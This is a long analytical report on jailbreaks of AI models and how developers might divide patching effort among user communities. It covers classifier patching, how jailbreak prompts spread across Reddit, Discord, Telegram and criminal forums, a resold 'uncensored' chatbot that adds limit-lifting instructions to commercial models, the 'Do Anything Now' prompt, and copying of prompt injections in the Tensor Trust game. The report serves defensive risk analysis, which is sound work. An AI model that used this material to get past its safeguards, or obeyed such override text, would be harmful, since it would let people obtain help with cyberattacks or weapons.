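# Allocating Jailbreak Patching Effort Across AI User Communities

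## Jailbreaks, patches and the users who share them

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help its developer meant it to refuse. Companies that run chatbots and coding agents build safeguards against requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harms. Some users look for ways past those safeguards, and the companies repair the gaps they learn about. A patch is any such repair, whether to the model, the filters around it or the rules on who may use it. People who find a jailbreak often share it, so the risk a user poses depends partly on whom that user learns from.

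Jailbreak Chat, a website that Alex Albert started in early 2023, is an early example. Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own. Visitors could submit prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Fortune (2023) reported that Albert's newsletter had several thousand followers by April. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site ranked prompts by net votes. A newcomer could therefore find the most popular ones at the top of the page and needed no skill beyond copying text.

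A developer facing this has limited staff time and computing, and its users have limited patience with wrongly blocked requests. The developer must decide how much of each to use on each kind of jailbreak and on each sharing community, meaning a group of users (such as a forum, a chat server or the customers of a reseller) among whom a working jailbreak tends to spread. Researchers have measured many of the relevant factors, such as how well a patch works and what it takes to find a jailbreak, but mostly in separate studies.

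### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests with little or no change, and a narrow one works on only a few. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's first months as a universal jailbreak. Users could attach it to almost any forbidden request, on subjects from cyberattacks to sexual content, and get an answer. Some definitions are stricter. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) call a jailbreak universal only if a person can apply it mechanically to a question and get the answer that unrestricted access would give. A prompt that gets past the refusals but makes the answers worse would not count as universal under that definition.

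The narrow case that drew most attention began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers could get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though it named the models. While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS described the severity as contested.

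A jailbreak's breadth affects how widely users share it as well as how much harm it does. A prompt built for one request is of little use to anyone with a different one. Piet and colleagues argue that such prompts also require more resources from the attacker, and they believe that most jailbreaks seen in public so far have been universal. Users edit the prompts they copy, especially once the original stops working. This produces a jailbreak family, a set of variants of one technique or original text. A developer gains very little by blocking only one wording in the family.

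### Safeguards, false positives and patches

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. A safety classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller, that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic describes a two-stage design for its newer classifiers. First, a probe that uses very little compute screens all traffic by reading the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. The probe then passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the exchange. This design adds about 1% to computing costs. Anthropic also uses access controls and offline monitoring, in which it looks for misuse after the event.

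The strength of such defenses varies a great deal between developers. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. Its report, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), found that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. Less than a week later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.) A model that withstands a test may still be broken by people who put in more effort than the testers did.

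A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, either by mistake or as a matter of policy. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, it blocked almost all biology queries to the model and sent them to a less capable one instead.

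A safeguard can also respond more to a prompt's resemblance to a jailbreak than to what the user wants. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested known jailbreaks on eight open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. One possible explanation is that these systems refuse any prompt that resembles a jailbreak. They would then score well on the benchmark but also refuse a novelist whose harmless prompt looked like one.

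What does a developer actually do when it patches a classifier? Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, worked through a version of the procedure:

- The developer collects one or a few examples of a jailbreak that worked.
- A language model writes imitations of them, a thousand for each technique, aimed at different harmful requests.
- The developer retrains the input classifier on the imitations together with ordinary harmless queries, then sets the blocking threshold so that the system refuses about as often as it did before.
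- Tests follow on new attacks, on altered versions of the technique and on harmless queries.

A classifier patch is quick mainly because it leaves the large model unchanged. Retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, and Piet and colleagues say the safety training of deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. New training can also shift a model's behavior on tasks unrelated to safety, so the developer has to test those again before release. A classifier does one job, so its developer only needs to check what it catches, what it wrongly blocks and whether it still runs fast enough. Piet and colleagues retrained theirs every week, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the simplest probes take so little compute to train that researchers can try several variants at once.

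The time a "quick" classifier update takes varies widely, however. Anthropic took less than three weeks to produce the new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. A broader revision takes longer because people have to decide what the classifier should block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update in which staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining and checking the result. That update was meant to reduce false positives, and it cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. In a worked example, Clymer and colleagues assume that a hypothetical developer updates both its classifiers and its main model every 24 hours. For the main model, that is far shorter than the lag that Piet and colleagues describe.

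### Counting users one at a time

A developer may want to estimate how many exposed users it has, meaning users who have a working jailbreak, whether they found it or received it. The simplest method is the independent-exposure model, which assumes that one user's chance of having a jailbreak does not depend on what other users have found. It multiplies the number of users by the discovery probability, p, which is each user's chance of finding a jailbreak unaided in a given period. For example, if there were a million users and p were one in 100,000, ten users would be exposed on average.

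Estimating jailbreak risk user by user is the natural place to start, because safeguard tests produce numbers that fit this approach. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons, the figure is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These are chances per attempt rather than per user, and users differ in how often and how skilfully they try, but the figures are easy to multiply across users. Developers also log, warn and ban accounts individually.

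Clymer and colleagues make a much more careful estimate, but they still work person by person. Members of a red team, who are paid to attack the safeguards, each try to get harmful requests answered, and the developer plots how many each one gets answered against the hours worked. The developer adds time for the account bans that real attackers would face, combines the curves into an estimate of the effort a misuser would need, and compares it with the time that would-be attackers are likely to be willing to put in. Clymer and colleagues do allow for sharing. Their red team may use social media and black markets, and their imagined developer buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price drops to what a novice might pay. But they treat sharing as something that makes one person's task easier, while a single post can make it easier for thousands of people on the same day.

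The independent model is close to right for some jailbreaks. For example, a narrow prompt that took weeks to build adds only one exposed user if its finder tells nobody. The model works less well for prompts that are shared publicly, like those on Jailbreak Chat.

### What a developer can divide among communities

A jailbreak patch seldom protects one community and not another, because users of the same model usually share its safeguards. If a classifier learns to block a prompt found on one chat server, it blocks that prompt for everyone. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an exception, since they are the same underlying model but Anthropic gives the version with fewer safeguards only to selected organizations. Even when a patch covers all users, the developer still has to choose where to look for jailbreaks, which families of jailbreaks to train against, which groups get stricter checks or access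 rules, and how fast to respond to each report.

Communities differ most in how hard their jailbreaks are to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many finders publish on X, since the bounty programs that would pay them also require confidentiality agreements with no end date. Other groups publish nothing. The same article cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking, and a developer that watches only public forums could miss what such a group has found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. If so, an hour spent finding a jailbreak may often be worth more than an hour spent improving the fix.

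A developer that has found several families of jailbreaks then has to choose which to train against. Training against a family that a dozen people use takes about as much work as training against one that ten thousand use, and carries a similar risk of blocking harmless requests. The size of the community matters indirectly, through the benefit of the training, which depends on who has the jailbreak now, who would get it next and what it lets them do.

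Stricter checks and access rules treat some users differently from others. The possible responses to a serious jailbreak that CNAS lists include correcting the safeguards as a whole, limiting access by verified identity, and cutting off public access. Clymer and colleagues describe identity checks, suspensions, bans and reports to the police. A rule aimed at a whole group, such as the customers of one reseller, will also affect people who have never tried a jailbreak.

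Developers can respond faster to some jailbreak reports than to others. A draft severity scale from Anthropic scores a cyber jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily an attacker could obtain it. On the last axis, a technique that is already public gets the top score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. CNAS proposes a similar measure called "diffusion". In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system that grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Anthropic's and CNAS's measures both describe how available a jailbreak is at the time of grading, but not how fast it is spreading between users. A developer deciding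 whether to work through the weekend on a patch would want to know both.

### What the effort consists of

Staff time is the most visible expense. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. After the June episode, it began creating a team to monitor key channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. Testing also takes staff time. CNAS cites more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming behind Anthropic's classifier results of January 2026, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that a developer who relies only on synthetic tests can fit its defenses to a limited set of cases.

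People used to have to label every example as a jailbreak or harmless, but fewer human labels are now needed. The detector that Piet and colleagues built used human labels from the first month only, then trained on its own predictions, and it did as well as a version retrained each week on full human labels. The method works while jailbreaks change gradually but fails on a completely new kind of attack, so people still need to judge the reports that are hardest to recognize. Training a probe also costs far less than training the main model, which is another reason to patch the classifier first.

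False positives waste users' time and reduce their goodwill toward the developer. If a service handled ten million harmless requests a day (an invented figure) and its classifier wrongly blocked only 0.1% of them, the rate at which Piet and colleagues report their main result, 10,000 would fail every day. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This affects every programmer who uses Fable 5, including those who never heard of the jailbreak.

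## How jailbreak prompts travel between users

The most detailed record of how people share jailbreaks covers ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. They classified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, based mainly on how users had tagged them and where they had posted them.

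Of the 803 accounts that posted at least one jailbreak, 632 (79%) did so only once, and Shen and colleagues conclude that most sharers were amateurs. Commenters often discussed whether the prompts worked. Another 28 accounts kept posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. They made up 3.5% of the accounts but, if few of their prompts overlapped, supplied more than a sixth of the jailbreaks. The busiest belonged to a Discord user who refined and shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

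Shen and colleagues also sorted the prompts into 131 groups. They measured how many small edits it would take to turn each prompt into each of the others, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and ran a standard network-clustering algorithm. The paper calls the groups "communities", but they contain prompts rather than people, and correspond to what the previous section called jailbreak families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users repost and edit a prompt once they find that it works, while other prompts soon disappear. That is plausible, but part of the difference arises because a family with more prompts has more chances to appear somewhere new.

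Most jailbreak prompt families appeared first on Reddit or Discord. They tended to reach websites last, an average of 23 days after first appearing elsewhere. The "Do Anything Now" family appeared on one Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and its variants took about a month to reach other Reddit forums and Discord. Some Discord users deliberately slowed the spread. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found comments in which users asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A developer that read only Reddit would have learned about that family almost five months late.

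The pattern changed in September 2023, when websites began supplying more than 75% of new jailbreaks. Two of the larger families appeared only on the site FlowGPT, where users had begun to package a prompt with a model so that visitors could use both at once.

All these figures count posts, and nobody knows how many people read a given post or tried the prompt in it. They also probably understate private sharing, because Shen and colleagues found Discord servers through a public directory, which would leave out unlisted groups. From the 20 largest servers that matched the word "ChatGPT", they kept the six with channels for collecting prompts.

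### Where people share jailbreaks now

Open Measures, a company that searches social platforms for security threats, has since found jailbreaking activity on several sites, mainly 4chan, Discord and Telegram. According to IT Brew's summary of the findings, *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, people discover jailbreaks on the anonymous forum 4chan, work on them together on Discord and sell the results on Telegram. X is a place to advertise, and posts there often link to Discord servers, although the report's author described X's role as "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

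*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which users first post discoveries on Reddit, then test them together on Discord, store the successful ones on GitHub and publicize them on X. This description comes from the paper's review of earlier work, not from the 198 items the team collected in early 2025. Open Measures concentrates on fringe platforms, which may be why its description doesn't include Reddit. In both descriptions, users improve prompts on Discord, which fits the behavior of the busiest account in 2023.

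Groups that formed for reasons other than jailbreaking also share prompts. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, recorded "sovereign citizens" (people who believe that ordinary laws do not bind them) using X and Telegram to swap prompts and links to chatbot conversations. They also helped each other get the answers they wanted from chatbots and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A developer looking for jailbreak forums might not find such a group.

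The best evidence on criminal forums comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which uses the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums. The researchers selected 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that seemed relevant to AI, sorted them by topic with software and read about 3,200 of them closely. A second sample extended the study to July 2026. Forum users reported early successes with jailbreaking, but frustration became widespread after late 2024. Methods were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many users turned to sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models, because developers cannot remotely patch models that people run themselves. However, they found these models slower and much less capable.

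If a typical jailbreak now lasts a week at most, one that takes 23 days to reach a website would no longer work when it got there, at least on mainstream models. The prompts that many people use today must therefore either spread much faster than those of 2023 or last longer than the typical prompt on these forums. However, the prompts that people discuss openly may be the ones that fail soonest, because a user with a jailbreak that still works has a good reason not to post it.

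Forum users respond quickly to new models. The day after Claude Fable 5 came out, a Russian-speaking user announced the release on a dark-web forum, according to the security company ZeroFox's *Flash Report*. ZeroFox also saw people discussing and offering jailbreaks for other Claude models on Telegram. It calls these jailbreaks "alleged", so some may never have worked.

Jailbreaks have also become harder to find and harder to pass on. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though the UK AI Security Institute, where Davies works, had still broken every system it tested. Hughes and colleagues say the jailbreaks that forum users discuss have become increasingly elaborate. Bitsight, another security company, describes a shift from prompts that people copy and paste to jailbreaking tools.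 A setup with several pieces of software takes more effort to copy than a paragraph of text.

These changes probably affect finding jailbreaks more than copying them. When anyone can find a jailbreak in ten minutes, users have little need to learn one from others. If it takes a skilled person seven hours, most people who want one will have to copy it or buy it. The number of exposed users may well fall, but a larger share of them will have gotten their jailbreak from another person.

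### Buying access to a jailbroken model

Some people pay to use a jailbreak they never see. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, examined Kriminal, a website that offers an "uncensored" chatbot in five plans, from free to $99 a month. Its operators told a cybercrime forum that the chatbot was not a jailbreak of someone else's model, but ThreatDown read the site's code and found that it passed customers' messages to commercial models, mainly xAI's Grok. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot for its instructions, it produced text that tells the underlying model to ignore its limits. ThreatDown concludes that the site adds this text to every request. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but did not show how the operators got access to it.

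Kriminal claims on its site to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* notes that nobody has verified these numbers. Even if they are correct, they average about eight messages per user, which suggests that most customers tried the service and did little with it.

When a jailbreak is resold, one operator maintains the prompt for all the customers. If the prompt stops working, they all lose it on the same day, and the operator has a strong incentive to find another to keep their subscriptions. The model's developer may see only the operator's account, or a few accounts, with hundreds or thousands of people behind them. The operator's other suppliers know even less. ThreatDown points out that the payment company can see that someone paid but not what they bought, and the hosting company sees only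 traffic.

The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes an earlier service of this kind, also built on Grok, which a user advertised on a criminal forum. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) quotes a ransomware specialist who says that underground marketplaces sell jailbroken frontier models, and ThreatDown (2026) calls the market "thriving".

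Hughes and colleagues are much more skeptical. They found plenty of people asking for free access to such services but almost nobody describing a success with one. After closing one well-known service, its apparent developers wrote that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a familiar jailbreak. Scams on the forums, mostly fake offers of access to Claude, also increased notably in 2026. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. But Kriminal was on the open web and in Google's search results, so its customers didn't need to visit a criminal forum, and a study of forums could easily miss them. Access is probably easy to buy, and most buyers probably get little from it.

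Hughes and colleagues also describe an active trade in ordinary chatbot accounts. Some users want cheaper subscriptions, and others want to get around bans. Because of this trade and the shared subscriptions that GNET found, a developer's count of accounts can differ considerably from the number of people who have a jailbreak.

### How many users try to jailbreak

Trying to get around a refusal is common. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed UK adults in June and July 2024. They screened a sample of 3,270, close to representative by age, sex and ethnicity, and analyzed answers from 906 people who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 28% of those who answered the question had deliberately tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused, half of them once and half several times. About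 36% of the screening sample were weekly users, so this comes to roughly one UK adult in ten.

Among weekly users, 168 of 520 men (32%) had tried jailbreaking, compared with 60 of 380 women (16%). Jailbreakers also rated their knowledge of chatbots more highly. Neither characteristic reliably predicted jailbreaking when Grosse and Ebert included both in one statistical model, so these traits would be a poor basis for deciding whom to watch. Participants gave three motives about equally often: entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits, and wanting a specific piece of information.

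The survey defined jailbreaking so broadly that it included a participant who had insisted on a harmless request the chatbot had misunderstood. Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether the attempts worked or where people got their prompts, so the 28% is of little use for estimating the discovery probability, p, which concerns users who find a jailbreak that works.

Far more people seem to try to jailbreak a model than ever share a method. Even if Shen and colleagues found only one sharer in a hundred, there would have been about 80,000 sharers in 2023, while ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users in its first two months. Most people who attempt a jailbreak must either improvise or use a method someone else posted. Neither study shows how many people do each.

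### Copying in the Tensor Trust game

To measure copying, a researcher has to know what each person saw and what they did next. An online game called Tensor Trust recorded both. Each player has a virtual bank account guarded by a language model. The player chooses an access code and writes instructions for the model, which should reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the code. Other players try to break in by submitting text, which the game inserts into the middle of the account owner's instructions. If the model replies with exactly "access granted", the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the money in the account. These attacks are prompt injections, inputs that lead a model to ignore its instructions.

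Each account has an attack history that shows its owner the full text of every attack on it, the model's reply, and the money lost. The designers wanted players to use it to repair their defenses and expected them to copy successful attacks too. Players couldn't read each other's attacks anywhere else in the game, so the database shows when a player received a text, who sent it, and when the player first used it on someone else.

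*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed all 563,349 attack records from June 17, 2023 to February 17, 2024. About 416,000 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. The rest were tests that players ran on their own defenses or in a practice area.

Chen and colleagues compared attack texts that a player received with texts the same player did not receive. Each time a player received a new text, the researchers selected up to five others that had circulated in the previous 24 hours among players with similar balances and the same guard model, but that this player had not received. They then checked which of the texts, received or not, the player used against someone else within a week. Comparing different players would have been misleading, because active players both receive and make more attacks. Here the player and the moment are the same for every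 text in a comparison, so differences in general activity cannot explain the result. The analysis covered 245,829 such events and about 1.2 million matched texts.

| Text | Players who used it on someone else within a week |
|---|---|
| Received, and it broke the player's defense | 10.0% |
| Received, and it made the model reveal the access code | 7.4% |
| Received, and it nearly worked | 1.0% |
| Received, and it failed | 0.72% |
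| Matched text that the player did not receive | 0.03% |

Players who copied a successful attack did so quickly, with 81% of the reuse within two weeks coming in the first day. The difference in reuse between successful attacks and matched texts stayed between 8.8 and 10.0 percentage points when Chen and colleagues adjusted for each text's popularity and for the text itself. It fell to 5.4 points when they excluded pairs of players who had each attacked the other at least five times, so feuds account for some of the copying.

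The near-misses were attacks whose replies began with "access granted" but went on to say something else, and the game scored them as failures. A research assistant who did not know what the study was about judged that 98% of a sample of these replies granted access at least in part. Players nevertheless reused near-misses about as rarely as ordinary failures, and seem to have judged an attack by whether it took money. But they were about as likely to use an edited version of a near-miss as an edited version of a success, so near-misses did have some influence.

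The players might have learned these attacks somewhere else, such as in a chat group they shared with the attacker. If so, they would probably have picked up the attacker's other texts as well. Chen and colleagues found that players used those other texts no more often than the matched texts. This makes a shared group a less likely explanation, but an attacker could still have passed on one particular text outside the game.

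Players who were already attacking others did most of the copying. Chen and colleagues measured how much more often a player reused a successful attack than a failed one. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, 4.5 points for those with one to nine attacks, and 17.4 points for those with 50 or more. Receiving a successful attack affected which text a player chose but did not make the player any more likely to start attacking. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six made their first attack with a text they had received.

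Copied texts were also much more effective than new ones. Texts that the attacker had received before first using them worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. The received texts made up 8.9% of attacks but 23.2% of successful hijacks, which are attacks that made the model grant access directly. These figures exclude very short texts and those that contained the access code.

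The 23.2% covers only texts that were identical apart from capitalization and spacing. In another 14.8% of successful hijacks, the attacker had earlier received a similar text. In a further 13.8%, other players had used the same text before, but the records do not show how the attacker got it. Between 23% and 52% of the successes may therefore have owed something to another player. Because the records show only the order of events, even the lower figure could include some players who had the idea independently.

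### Estimating how far a copied text spreads

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of other users to whom one exposed user passes a jailbreak. If R is below 1, each round of copying tends to be smaller than the one before, and the spread eventually stops. Chen and colleagues do not calculate R, but their data allow a rough estimate. They found 3,896 cases in which a player received a text before first using it. In 18% of these cases, the sender had also received the text from someone else. The longest chain ran through seven players.

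Suppose that N players copy a text directly from the first person to use it, and that each copier leads to an average of R more copiers. This is a simple branching process. The second generation then has N × R copiers, the third has N × R², and so on. If R is below 1, the total over all generations is

N + NR + NR² + … = N / (1 − R).

The first generation is N of that total, a share of 1 − R, so all the later generations together have a share of R. In Tensor Trust that share was 18%, so R was about 0.18. At that rate, 100 first-generation copies would lead to about 22 later ones before the copying stopped.

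This R applies only to texts that someone had already copied, and most texts were never copied. The game's records contain 271,378 different texts and about 3,200 first-generation copies, or roughly 0.01 copies per text. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the total includes texts that were too short for the copying analysis and texts that players only tested on themselves. An average over all texts also obscures the few that spread widely. One text reached 302 players and broke the defenses of 61% of them, and 38 of the 302 used it on someone else within a week.

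Even among copied texts, 0.18 is an average over players and texts that probably differed a great deal. If every copier had the same R, the expected number of copies in the seventh generation or later would be only about 0.13 among the 3,896. One chain ran through seven players, which is weak evidence that some texts spread much more easily than others. The 0.18 estimate may also be too low, since it leaves out edited copies and anything players shared outside the game.

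On a forum, the same calculation could badly understate the spread, because it measures how much copiers pass on and leaves out how many people the original poster reaches. If one person posts a jailbreak and a thousand readers copy it but tell nobody, every copy is first-generation. With no later copies, the estimated R is zero, even though a thousand users are newly exposed. This matters less in Tensor Trust, because an attacker sends a text to one account at a time.

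The game also gave attackers no way to hide an attack from the players they used it on, so anyone who used a good one gave it to a rival. On Discord or 4chan, people who find a jailbreak can choose to post it, sell it or keep it, and the Discord users who asked others to keep quiet had made that choice. Some of the best jailbreaks may therefore never reach a forum, but those that do can reach many people at once.

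Forum readers also have different information from Tensor Trust players, who saw an attack work on their own accounts. A reader of Jailbreak Chat had only votes and comments to go on. When Piet and colleagues simulated that site's users, they assumed that a novice picks a prompt with a probability proportional to its net votes, while an experienced user follows the prompts that are gaining votes fastest. A novice would be twice as likely to choose a prompt with 200 net votes as one with 100, even if the 200-vote prompt was older and no longer worked. These are assumptions rather than measurements, but they allow for inexperienced newcomers who copy whatever is popular, a group that was rare among Tensor Trust's attackers.

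The attacks were different too. They were prompt injections against 2023 models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the players were competing for virtual money in a game that permitted attacks, whereas someone who uses a jailbreak on a current model may lose their account. Repairs also worked differently in the game, because a player who fixed a defense protected only one account, and the same text could keep working against everyone else.

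## Why treating users as independent gives the wrong risk

If users share jailbreaks, the independent-exposure model can underestimate the average number of exposed users by a factor of thousands. Even if the developer corrects the average, the model still makes the number of exposed users look much more predictable than it is. The derivation below illustrates both errors with invented numbers and a simple model that is not taken from published work.

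### Exposure with and without sharing

Take a community of n users over a fixed period, such as a month. With discovery probability p and no sharing, the expected number of exposed users is

np.

If users do share, each of them can get a jailbreak in two ways:

- The user finds one, with probability p.
- The user does not find one (probability 1 − p), but somebody else does and it reaches this user. The chance that none of the other n − 1 users finds one is (1 − p)^(n−1), so the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1). The jailbreak then reaches this user with probability s, the sharing probability.

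Adding the two probabilities and multiplying by n gives the expected number of exposed users with sharing:

n × [p + (1 − p) × s × (1 − (1 − p)^(n−1))].

Suppose the community has 10,000 users, p is 0.00001 (one in 100,000) and s is 0.5. The independent model gives an average of 0.1 exposed users. With sharing, there is a 9.5% chance that somebody else finds a jailbreak and a 50% chance that it then reaches any particular user, so each user has about a 4.8% chance of exposure. Sharing alone therefore raises the average to about 476 exposed users, almost 4,800 times as many.

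When np is far below 1, doubling the size of a community roughly quadruples the expected number of exposed users. The chance that somebody finds a jailbreak is about np, and the jailbreak reaches about sn people, so the expected number exposed is roughly s × p × n². With the same p and s, a community of 1,000 would have about 5 exposed users on average, compared with 476 for a community of 10,000. Ten groups of 1,000 with no contact between them would have only about 50 in total.

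The number of exposed users grows more slowly with community size when np is far above 1, because someone has almost certainly found a jailbreak already and further finders make little difference. A community of 100,000 would have about 31,600 exposed users. A community of a million would have about 500,000, which is n × s.

The n² result requires s to stay the same as the community grows, which is doubtful for very large communities, where few members read every post. If a find reached a fixed number of people regardless of the community's size, exposure would grow only in proportion to n while finds were rare, but it would still be far higher than np. For example, if a find reached only 2% of the 10,000 members, the average would be about 19 exposed users, compared with 0.1 under np.

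The formula simplifies in other ways too. It uses the same s whether one person or fifty people found a jailbreak, and it ignores the time a jailbreak takes to spread, during which the developer may patch it. It also counts everyone who has a jailbreak, though many may never use it. In the Tensor Trust game, players reused only 10% of the attacks that had broken their own defenses.

### The right average with the wrong spread

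Suppose the developer learns from its logs that an average of 476 users a month have a working jailbreak. It still treats users as independent but raises each user's probability to 4.76% to match that average. The standard deviation, which measures how far the monthly number typically falls from its average, is then √(10,000 × 0.0476 × 0.9524), or about 21. The developer would expect between 410 and 540 exposed users in nearly every month.

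With sharing, the number of exposed users is almost never close to 476. About 90.5% of the time, nobody finds a jailbreak and nobody is exposed. The other 9.5% of the time, someone finds one and about 5,000 users are exposed. The standard deviation is roughly 5,000 × √(0.0952 × 0.9048), or 1,467, which is 69 times as large as it would be if users were independent.

This difference affects staffing. If the developer's staff can investigate 600 exposed accounts a month, they would practically never fall behind under the independent model. But if users share jailbreaks, the staff would have nothing to investigate in most months and 5,000 accounts about once in ten months.

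Past experience can also mislead the developer. Ten months in a row with no exposed users has a 37% chance of happening, and a developer that had seen ten such months might reasonably conclude that its safeguards were working. Under the independent model with an average of 476, even one such month would be practically impossible.

Statisticians describe this kind of clustering with the intra-group correlation, which measures how well one member's outcome predicts another's. It is 0 if one user's exposure doesn't help predict anyone else's, and 1 if the members of a group are always all exposed or all unexposed. In the example, a randomly chosen user has a 4.8% chance of being exposed. If the developer learns that another user is exposed, that chance rises to about 50%, because somebody must have found a jailbreak.

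The correlation is easy to calculate if we ignore the few users who find a jailbreak themselves. Let D be the chance that somebody in the community finds one. Each user is exposed with probability sD, and any two users are both exposed with probability s²D. The covariance between two users is therefore s²D − s²D², and the variance for one user is sD(1 − sD). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

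correlation = s(1 − D) / (1 − sD).

With s at 0.5 and D at 0.095, this is about 0.475.

The correlation multiplies the variance of the total by a factor called the design effect. Survey researchers use it when they sample whole groups, such as school classes, because pupils in the same class tend to resemble each other. For a group of n people, it equals 1 + (n − 1) × correlation, which here is 1 + 9,999 × 0.475, or about 4,750. Its square root, about 69, is the ratio between the two standard deviations.

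Dividing the 10,000 users by the design effect gives about 2, so good and bad luck average out across this community about as well as they would across two independent people. Even with a much weaker correlation of 0.01, the design effect would be about 101 and the standard deviation ten times what the independent model gives.

Clymer and colleagues assume in their risk model that each misuse attempt is independent of the others. This has little effect on their main result, the expected harm per year, because an average does not depend on correlation as long as each attempt's chance of success is right. But the assumption would matter a great deal to a developer that wanted to know the chance of a very bad year.

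Clymer and colleagues also warn that people with no harmful intent may find universal jailbreaks and share them. To test this, they simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit because the misuse they consider takes a long time to carry out. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak's release does not change how many people attempt misuse. That seems optimistic, since a widely shared jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

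### When independence is a reasonable assumption

The independent model works well for most narrow jailbreaks, because s is close to zero and the sharing formula reduces to np. Narrow jailbreaks are also less useful for long tasks. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it concentrates on universal jailbreaks because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the effort required grows exponentially with the number of exchanges. For example, an attacker with a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards each time would have only a 0.5% chance of doing so 50 times in a row.

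This argument is weaker when a single answer is enough to cause harm. A narrow jailbreak can also spread if many people happen to want the same thing.

Treating users as independent is also reasonable when the person who finds a jailbreak shares neither the prompt nor the access it gives. Kriminal's operators hid their prompt but sold access, so the independent model would not fit their customers.

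Some jailbreaks depend on skill that the finder cannot easily pass on. A person who adapts to the model's replies over a long conversation may not be able to write down a method a novice could follow. CNAS's proposed severity scale allows for this by distinguishing between publishing a technique and publishing a prompt. However, if someone turns the skill into a tool, other people can use the jailbreak without having the skill themselves.

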